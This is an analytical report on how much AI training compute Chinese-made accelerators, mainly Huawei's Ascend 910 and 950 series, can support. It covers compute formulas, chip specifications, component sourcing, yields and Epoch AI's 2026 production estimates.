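# The largest AI training run feasible on Chinese-made accelerators

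## What determines the size of a training run

Training is the stage of building an AI model in which computers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until it does its task well. Training the large language models behind current chatbots and software agents takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. The American company Nvidia supplies most of them. Because the United States restricts the sale of Nvidia's better chips to China, Chinese developers have turned in part to domestic substitutes, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. How large a training run a cluster of Ascend chips can support therefore helps show how far China's AI industry can go on its own hardware, although many Ascend chips contain silicon or memory from abroad.

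The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The largest runs worldwide probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

### Pre-training and the FLOP

Training a language model starts with pre-training. The model receives text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token at every position. The training software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The chips must exchange results at every step before starting the next, so pre-training needs a large cluster with fast connections.

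Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces the successful attempts. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that much of this work consists of running many independent copies of the model, and it depends less on one tightly connected machine. Post-training can still be large. The developer Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 of the same chips for about four weeks (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), roughly twice the chip-time. Below, "run" means a pre-training run unless stated otherwise.

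A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is the speed of a chip or cluster, and people often confuse it with FLOP, which measures an amount of work. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, which manufacturers count as two FLOP. Some measuring software counts it as one, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns about this discrepancy.

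Compute is useful for comparing training runs because it does not depend on which chips were used. Ten thousand chips running for three months could supply very different amounts of compute, depending on whether the year was 2016 or 2026 and whether the chips were Ascend or Nvidia. Compute is also useful because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A 2023 US executive order used compute to set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Compute is an imperfect guide to ability, since better data and methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

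### What the chips can supply

The first way to calculate a run's compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × goodput share × seconds

The number of chips includes only those working on the run together, which may be far fewer than a company owns. Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which a chip would reach only if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time.

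Chips never reach their theoretical peak speed in training, because they wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and because some calculations do not fill the hardware evenly. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes to useful model arithmetic while the run is progressing. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token requires, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database of models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. Recent figures can be lower, such as the 21% that Beam's pre-training reached in steady operation.

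The goodput share is the fraction of elapsed time spent on training steps that survive into the final model. In a cluster of thousands of chips something fails often, and each time the run loses time to detecting the failure, restarting, and repeating the work done since the model was last saved. *MoFa* (2025) calls much the same quantity the "effective pretraining time ratio", but also counts the time spent saving copies as lost. Many estimates combine MFU and goodput into a single utilisation rate. The European Commission (2025) does so in its guidance on the EU's AI Act, which calculates compute as the product of the number of chips, duration, peak speed and average utilisation. This works, but subtracting downtime from such an estimate would count the failures twice.

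A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s. At an MFU of 30%, the useful speed is 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and a goodput share of 80% lowers the average to 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster performs about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of useful training, less than a quarter of the total it would reach at the peak speed on the chips' data sheet.

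Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving the MFU shrinks the training run as much as halving the number of chips. Errors multiply too, so if each of the five factors is 25% too high, the estimate is about three times the true value.

### What the model demands

The second formula starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the chip multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, using 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the parameter, to correct it, and how the error depends on the layer's input, to work out corrections for earlier layers. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds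 4 FLOP.

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but activates only 23.4 billion per token, because it sends each token through 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. A dense model of the same total size would need about 21 times the compute to train on the same text. The cluster must still hold every parameter in memory, though, and it must pass tokens between chips that hold different experts, which tends to lower MFU.

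Reflection published enough about Beam to test the two formulas against each other.

| | Invented example | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 6,144 |
| Peak per chip, 16-bit (FLOP/s) | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 |
| MFU, average | 30% | 18% |
| Goodput share | 80% | 77% |
| Days | 100 | 21.9 |
| **Compute from the chips (FLOP)** | **2.1 × 10^25** | **3.6 × 10^24** |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 23.4 billion |
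| Training tokens | 35 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| **Compute from the model (FLOP)** | **2.1 × 10^25** | **3.3 × 10^24** |

The two results agree in the invented example because its token count could be chosen to make them match. For Beam they differ by about 8%, which is close for figures this heavily rounded; the European Commission accepts an error of 30% in developers' own estimates. The hardware formula here uses Beam's average MFU of 18%. This is below the steady-state 21% because the chips needed a median of 34 minutes after a restart to get back to 90% of their normal pace. Using 21% would make the hardware formula's result more than a quarter higher than the other formula's.

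The short formula omits two things. One is attention, the operation by which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The computation it requires grows with the length of the text that the model handles at once, and the parameter count does not reflect this. The omission comes to about 2% for Beam, which restricts most of its attention layers to the nearest 512 tokens, but it can be much larger. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) puts attention at 22% of the total for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. The European Commission's guidance treats attention as negligible when the number of parameters is far greater than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The 8-billion-parameter model passes that test by a factor of more than ten million, so the test is arguably too loose to be useful.

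Whether a developer counts attention also changes the MFU. The same model at the same speed would show 30% with attention and 23% without.

The other omission is recomputation. To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. This takes chip time but adds nothing to the model, and the usual definition of MFU also leaves it out. Both formulas therefore still describe the same quantity, and a cluster that recomputes a lot because its chips are short of memory will have a low MFU.

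### Precision

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each value. BF16, long the standard format for training, uses 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits makes values less exact but saves memory, and 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit on chips that support it. Developers usually mix formats. Beam's training, for example, used mainly BF16 but kept the most sensitive calculations at 32 bits.

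A peak speed consequently means nothing until someone names its precision. The invented chip above does 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16. Its brochure might truthfully advertise 2 × 10^15 in FP8, and perhaps 4 × 10^15 with "sparsity", a feature that skips some of the multiplications by zero and that ordinary training does not use. Put the last figure into the formula, leave the MFU at 30%, and the run comes out four times too large. (A "dense" peak, one without this feature, has nothing to do with a dense model.)

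An MFU figure also needs a label stating which precision's peak it was calculated from. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the peak for the precision in use, whereas *Format-Aware Fusion* divides by the BF16 peak even when training runs in 4-bit arithmetic. Both methods are legitimate, but multiplying an MFU calculated from one peak by the other peak gives the wrong throughput.

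Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 on the same cluster can therefore increase a run's compute by up to about a factor of two. The gain is usually smaller because time spent waiting for memory and the network does not fall in proportion to the time spent on arithmetic.

### A country, a developer and a run

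Statements about "China's compute" can refer to at least three quantities, and they differ by orders of magnitude.

A country's total compute is the combined speed of all its accelerators. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same speed on paper. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the national total. That implies a total of about 2 million, although the smuggling estimate alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. With 2 million H100s and the other factors from the invented example, the supply formula gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Nobody in China could carry out a run of that size. The chips are spread across many companies and buildings, a large share of them are Nvidia's, and many are in use answering users' requests.

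Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, not far below the rough figure for all of China. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers and the rest to research and development.

The final run, which produces the released model, uses only part of the research half. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts its share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, at 12% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and final runs tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments, so their share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

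The percentages describe spending over a year, so a run that consumes 10% of a year's research compute can use more than a tenth of the developer's research chips at once. It could, for example, occupy all of them for 36 days. The size of the final run is limited by how many chips the developer can free at once, how long it can free them, and whether they can work as one machine.

### Demonstrated level and feasible ceiling

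The demonstrated level is the compute of the largest documented training run completed on Ascend or comparable Chinese chips. It currently appears to be around 10^25 FLOP, Cunningham's estimate for LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. The feasible ceiling is the compute of the largest run the available chips could support under stated assumptions, whether or not anyone has tried it.

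The largest training run feasible on Chinese-made accelerators can be much larger than the largest one demonstrated, for reasons unrelated to the chips' limits. A company may reserve its Nvidia hardware for its most important run, or decide that a smaller model will sell better. Something similar has happened in the United States, where Epoch AI observed that data centre construction continued while the growth of training runs slowed, leaving more compute available relative to the size of each run.

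The calculated ceiling is less certain than the size of a completed run, which is proof that the chips, network and software worked together for weeks. The calculation assumes that they would, often at a scale where nobody has measured the MFU or counted the failures. The following sections cover each factor in turn, starting with the speed of the Ascend chips and the origin of their parts.

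## What Ascend chips can do and which parts are made in China

An accelerator such as an Ascend combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory, which holds the parameters and other data, in one package. Fast accelerators normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that thousands of fine wires connect to the logic. Huawei designs the logic dies, contract manufacturers produce them, and memory companies supply the memory. These suppliers have changed over the years, largely because of US export controls, and two chips with the same name can contain parts from different countries.

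Four Ascend chips matter for training runs in 2026. The 910B has one logic die. The 910C combines two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 950PR and 950DT use the same newer pair of dies and differ mainly in their memory.

| | 910B | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1 | 2, about 665 mm² each | 2, about 400 mm² each | 2, about 400 mm² each |
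| 16-bit peak, matrix units only (TFLOP/s) | 295 | 758 | 433 | 487 |
| 16-bit peak, as advertised (TFLOP/s) | 280–400 | about 781 | 425–486 | up to 547 |
| FP8 peak, matrix units only (TFLOP/s) | none | none | 866 | 974 |
| FP8 peak, as advertised (TFLOP/s) | none | none | 804–919 | up to 1,034 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 or 64 | 128 | 112 or 128 | 96 or 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.8 or 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 or 1.6 | 4.0 |
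| Volume shipment | about early 2023 | early 2025 | early 2026 | planned for late 2026 |

One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP per second, so the invented chip in the previous section ran at 1,000 TFLOP/s in BF16. The matrix-only figures for the two 950 chips are for their fastest versions.

The 950DT, the newest chip, is about a third slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. It is faster only in FP8, which the 910C lacks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 8-bit integers as the 910C's only 8-bit format, and developers use those mainly to run finished models. A developer that trains in BF16 would therefore lose speed by replacing its 910Cs with the same number of 950DTs.

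The 950DT's shipping date is the least certain. Huawei said in September 2026 that the Ascend 950 had entered commercial use, according to *Ascend 910*, a reference page compiled from Huawei's documents and news reports. But "Ascend 950" covers both the 950PR and the 950DT, and the 950PR went into production first, so the statement may refer only to the 950PR.

### Why published speeds differ

An Ascend die contains a few dozen AI cores. In the 910B, each core has one matrix unit, which multiplies blocks of numbers, and two smaller vector units, which handle other steps such as normalising a layer's output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei counted only the matrix units when it advertised the speed of the original Ascend 910 of 2019, but counted the vector units too for the 910B. CSET attributes 20 TFLOP/s of the top 910B's apparent 80 TFLOP/s gain over its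 predecessor to this change.

CSET reproduces Huawei's advertised speeds by multiplying 8,704 operations per core per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. For a 20-core 910B running at 1.8 GHz, this gives 313 TFLOP/s. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific computing on these chips, gives 294.9 TFLOP/s for the matrix units of a 20-core 910B. At the same clock speed, that is exactly 8,192 operations per core per cycle, which leaves 512 of CSET's 8,704 for the two vector units. The exact match suggests that 294.9 is a theoretical peak calculated from the design. The figure therefore supports CSET's calculation but does not show that a 910B reaches this speed in practice.

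Xue and colleagues report 378.9 TFLOP/s per 910C die, or 758 per chip. Huawei's figure is higher. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote on the company's chip plans, Xu (2025) put a system of 384 chips at up to 300,000 TFLOP/s, or about 781 per chip. Counting the vector units would raise Xue and colleagues' figure to about 805, so Huawei's may include them at a slightly lower clock speed. Some older descriptions of the 910C are much less accurate. CSET found that Huawei had cut the core count in its documentation from 50 to 24, and concluded that the 910C would be no faster than a 910B. But the chip that Xue and colleagues describe has 50 cores, 25 on each of its two dies.

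The advertised speeds of the 950 series also combine matrix and vector units. The matrix units work twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats. If the vector units contribute the same amount to both totals, subtracting the 950DT's 16-bit speed (547 TFLOP/s) from its FP8 speed (1,034 TFLOP/s) gives a 16-bit speed of 487 TFLOP/s for the matrix units, which leaves 60 TFLOP/s for the vector units. In 4-bit arithmetic, where the matrix units run at four times their 16-bit speed, the two would total 2,008 TFLOP/s, close to the 2,007 that Huawei lists.

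Nearly all the FLOP in the model-side formula for training compute come from matrix multiplications, so the matrix-only peak is the better starting point for an estimate. The choice matters little for the 910C, because Huawei's figure is only 3% higher than the matrix-only peak, but the advertised 16-bit speed of the 950DT is 12% higher.

Chip names can also cause confusion, because Huawei sells versions with different numbers of working cores under the same name. The 910B has 20 to 25 working cores, depending on the version, and advertised speeds from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s. The 950DT has 28, 32 or 36 cores. A cluster of 950DTs could be more than a fifth slower than the table indicates if its chips are the 28-core version.

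### Memory bandwidth and the 950PR

Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for prefill, when a trained model reads a user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. Both chips have the same logic dies, but the 950PR's memory delivers at most 1.6 TB/s of data, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT and 3.2 TB/s for the 910C.

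Bandwidth matters because the matrix units sit idle when data arrive too slowly. A chip's matrix speed divided by its bandwidth is the amount of arithmetic it must do per byte to stay busy. In BF16, this is about 271 FLOP per byte for the 950PR and about 122 for the 950DT. A BF16 parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass, so a layer that processes 256 tokens at once does at most 256 FLOP per byte of parameters it reads. That is more than enough to keep the 950DT busy but slightly too little for the 950PR.

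Training batches contain far more than 256 tokens, but a mixture-of-experts model splits them among its experts. The Beam model described in the previous section sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives one token in 32 on average, or 256 tokens from a group of 8,192.

Other parts of training do only a few operations on each value, such as adding a layer's input to its output or updating the parameters at the end of a step. How long these take depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth, and they take two and a half times as long on the 950PR as on the 950DT. A run on 950PRs would therefore have a lower MFU than the same run on 950DTs.

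Training on the 950PR would be possible. Nvidia's H100, on which developers have trained many large models, has a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s and needs about 295 FLOP per byte in BF16 to stay busy, slightly more than the 950PR. Developers reach that level with larger batches and software that combines several steps before writing the result back to memory. The 950PR is a poor training chip compared with the 950DT, but an estimate that gives it no training value is probably too strict.

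### Where the logic dies and memory come from

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the logic dies of the original Ascend 910. In 2020 the United States extended its export controls to foreign factories, which forced TSMC to stop making them. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and took at least two years to redesign the chip as the 910B. CSET reports that SMIC is believed to make the 910B on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process.

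Huawei later regained access to TSMC through an intermediary called Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. In 2024, Huawei used Sophgo to buy roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies. Analysts who took apart a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

*Ascend 910* instead names SMIC as the maker of the 910C's logic dies. Both accounts could be true of different chips, since a teardown shows where the parts in the opened samples came from but not what share of all 910Cs contain the same parts. Epoch AI says "many" of the dies reportedly came from TSMC.

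Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. Most were Samsung HBM2E, an older type with 16 GB per stack. A 910C uses eight of these. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and the remaining stacks are too slow for the 950DT, which requires HBM3 or better.

Huawei can get HBM for the 950DT from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC, but both have only begun to expand HBM production. It can also use smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that a quarter of the 950DTs made in 2026 will use smuggled memory, but it infers the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result "highly speculative".

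Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the slower and cheaper memory common in phones, because the memory modules in a purported photograph are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large volumes by early 2026, so it is a plausible supplier, though the silicon's maker cannot be identified from Huawei's product names.

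### Three meanings of "domestic"

"Chinese-made accelerator" can describe any of these chips, depending on how strictly one takes the phrase. The estimates below use three meanings, each narrower than the one before:

- **Chinese-designed:** a Chinese company designed the chip, wherever its parts came from.
- **Chinese-logic:** a factory in China also made the logic dies, but the memory may be foreign.
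- **All-Chinese:** factories in China made both the logic dies and the memory.

| Chip | Chinese-designed | Chinese-logic | All-Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | Yes | Yes, if SMIC made the dies | No |
| 910C | Yes | Only those with SMIC dies | No |
| 950PR | Yes | Probably | Probably, if CXMT supplies the memory |
| 950DT | Yes | Probably | Only those with CXMT or XMC memory |

The entries for the 950 series include "probably" because they rest on Epoch AI's expectation that SMIC makes most of these dies. Leftover TSMC wafers cannot easily supply dies for the 950, which uses a new design that, according to Epoch AI, is made on a newer SMIC process, N+3.

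Even the strictest definition of "Chinese-made" does not cover the equipment in the factories. SMIC relies on imported lithography machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for the most advanced ones before 2030. An all-Chinese chip is therefore not evidence that China could build the whole supply chain alone.

### Why die area and yield limit speed

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto a wafer, layer by layer. The most advanced factories use machines that print very fine lines with extreme-ultraviolet light, which has a short wavelength. US-led export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses longer-wavelength light and prints the finest layers in several passes. The extra passes slow production, raise costs and add chances for error. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that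 Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

Huawei could compensate for the lower density with more silicon per chip, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield, meaning the share of dies without one, drops exponentially as the area grows:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Larger dies are more likely to contain defects. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies with the same defect density would. At that density, about 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies and 35% of the 950's 400 mm² dies would work. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would provide roughly 3.3 times as many working dies.

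The 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic despite its newer process, probably in large part because it contains less logic, about 800 mm² compared with 1,330 mm². In this example, though, Huawei gets twice as much working silicon from each wafer, and a developer can join more chips together to recover the lost speed.

SMIC's true defect density is not public, and the formula exaggerates the penalty for large dies because a defect does not always ruin the whole die. If the defect falls within an AI core, Huawei can switch that core off and sell the chip as a slower version. CSET suggests this as one explanation for the 910B's 20 to 25 active cores, down from as many as 32 in the original 910. The other is that Huawei shrank the die to get more chips from SMIC's limited capacity.

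Packaging more small dies together can also raise speed, but it has its own yield problem because one assembly mistake can waste several good logic dies and their memory.

### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, reaches 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 in FP8. The 910C's matrix units reach about 77% of the H100's 16-bit speed. The 950DT has about half the H100's speed in either format but somewhat more memory bandwidth.

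To convert Ascends into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, because the 910C has no FP8, but compares the 950 in FP8. A 910C therefore counts as nearly 0.8 of an H100 and a 950DT as about 0.5, even though a 950DT training in FP8 could perform more operations per second than a 910C training in BF16.

Huawei's gap with newer Nvidia chips depends heavily on precision. Epoch AI compares the B300 with the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, at 13,500 TFLOP/s against about 2,000, a ratio of nearly 7. Beam's developers trained on the GB300, which has the same processor as the B300. Its 16-bit peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s, three times that of a 910C and between four and five times that of a 950DT. The gap with the 950DT is smaller in 16-bit arithmetic because the B300 runs six times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit, while the 950DT's matrix units speed up only fourfold. Developers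 still train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so the 4-bit comparison overstates Huawei's disadvantage in training.

Rubin, the generation after the B300, widens the gap further. Epoch AI's ratios imply that it reaches about 35,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, 17.5 times the 950's speed. Its memory bandwidth is 22 TB/s, more than five times the 950DT's. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia in speed per chip and expects the lag to last until at least 2030.

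### The 960 and 970

In 2025 Xu promised a new generation roughly every year, each with double the computing speed of the last. The 960 was due in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later. In September 2026 Huawei's deputy chairman, David Wang, moved the 960 forward. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the 960DT, the training version, will now arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, three months early.

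The most detailed specifications come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the technology site The Register. The speeds below are advertised peaks.

| | 950DT | 960DT | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | 2028 |
| FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 1,034 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| 4-bit (TFLOP/s) | 2,007 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
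| Memory (GB) | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

*Ascend 910* lists Huawei's totals for a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, which work out to about 1,950 TFLOP/s per chip in FP8 and 3,900 in 4-bit arithmetic. The 960DT's speeds are consistent with these figures. If its 16-bit speed is again about half its FP8 speed, the 960DT would roughly match an H100, almost five years after the H100's release.

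Since 2025, Huawei has lowered the 970's FP8 target from 4,000 to 3,600 TFLOP/s and raised its 4-bit target from 8,000 to 14,000. These changes help customers who run finished models more than those who train new ones, unless training in 4-bit formats becomes common. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

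An early 960DT would not necessarily increase China's total computing power. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make its dies with the same N+3 process as the 950's, so most of the doubling in speed has to come from larger dies or more of them. The 970 will probably use N+4, which increases transistor density by only about 20%. The 960DT also needs twice as much memory as the larger version of the 950DT. If the supply of dies and HBM stays the same, Huawei can make only about half as many 960DTs as 950DTs. A developer would have fewer chips to connect and fewer that could fail, but the combined peak speed would be about the same.

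## How many training chips China can make

Huawei provides most of China's domestic AI hardware, so Chinese production depends largely on how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish. It can make many slower chips or fewer faster ones, but the total computing power it ships depends on how much silicon and memory its suppliers deliver.

### From wafer to finished chip

SMIC prints logic dies on silicon wafers, tests the dies and discards those that fail. Memory manufacturers use other wafers to make DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. To make HBM, they thin the DRAM dies, stack eight or more and connect the layers vertically. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks together. The packaging yield is the share of these assemblies that work.

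A chip needs all its parts, so the scarcest one sets the output:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

If Huawei has logic dies for two million chips but memory for only one million, it can make at most one million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast a similar memory shortage for 2025. It expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish the rest.

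### The limit from logic wafers

A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 143 complete dies of 400 mm², the size used in the Ascend 950. At the defect density in the previous section's yield example, 35% of them work, which leaves 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. If 80% of packages succeed, the wafer yields 20 finished chips. SMIC could then make 4.8 million 950s a year from 20,000 wafers a month. The 910C's dies are larger, so only about 80 fit on a wafer, and 18% of them work. Each wafer therefore yields roughly six chips, and 20,000 wafers a month would give 1.4 million a year.

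SMIC can probably process far more than 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7 nm and more advanced processes at 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories.

They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That cannot be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works. Millions per year would fit both the wafer count and their other figures, though Huawei still doesn't have enough memory for that many dies.

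Yields are the least certain input to this calculation because SMIC does not publish them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that put SMIC's 7 nm yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. The examples above already assume yields below 50%. Phone processors also take up some of the wafer supply, and some of SMIC's lines may be unable to run the newer N+3 process that the 950 needs.

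### The limit from memory

The equivalent calculation for HBM gives far fewer chips per wafer. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, models CXMT's yields for eight-layer HBM3 at about 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking. Assuming a DRAM wafer holds 500 HBM-sized dies, it provides 175 good ones, enough for almost 22 stacks, of which about 15 work. A 950DT uses four stacks, so after packaging losses one memory wafer supports about three finished chips, compared with 20 for a logic wafer.

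CXMT also devotes few wafers to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI uses these estimates in its model of Huawei's production, with two adjustments for timing. It treats each estimate as the rate at the end of the year, not the annual average, and it assumes that five months pass between the start of a memory wafer and the finished chip. A wafer started in September 2026 therefore counts towards 2027. A steady 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 a year, but the two adjustments cut 2026 output to a quarter of that, equivalent to about 90,000 wafers.

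The model assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, or 67,500 wafers' worth, and all of XMC's, which it assumes is a tenth of CXMT's total. Together that is 76,500 wafers, enough for about 230,000 950DTs at three chips per wafer. Epoch AI's own median is 240,000. The match is partly luck, since 500 dies per wafer is a round guess, but the calculation shows how a memory company with hundreds of thousands of wafers a month can supply so few AI chips.

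CXMT could switch more wafers to HBM, but it has little commercial reason to do so. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and during the current memory shortage it earns a higher profit margin. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project in CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing. Their HBM forecast already assumes that the Chinese government will push the company to make more.

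### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It calculates this total by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Mainly stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
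| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

The last column divides up Epoch AI's total using the conversion rates in the previous section. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, and they provide 14% of the computing power.

The 910C figure depends on how much of the foreign stockpile is left. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the roughly 13 million HBM stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the US controls. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them used 7.6 million at an 80% packaging yield. The remaining 2.8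 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 and brings the total to the 430,000 in the table.

At the yields in the logic example, all 1.5 million chips would require about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of SMIC's estimated capacity in 2026. Even if yields were half as high, there would still be enough logic dies.

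The uncertainty is considerable. Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's in the central estimate and 6% at the top of the confidence interval. If Nvidia's output were as expected, 6% would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of past shipments, most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the median. A forecast for 2026 should be at least as uncertain. Half of the units in the forecast are 950PRs, and the number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

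News from November 2026 suggests that the 950DT figure is too high. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. The first computing cluster built with 950DTs began work only in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the price of a 950DT card above 250,000 yuan, so the cluster's entire budget of 1 billion yuan would buy fewer than 4,000 cards.

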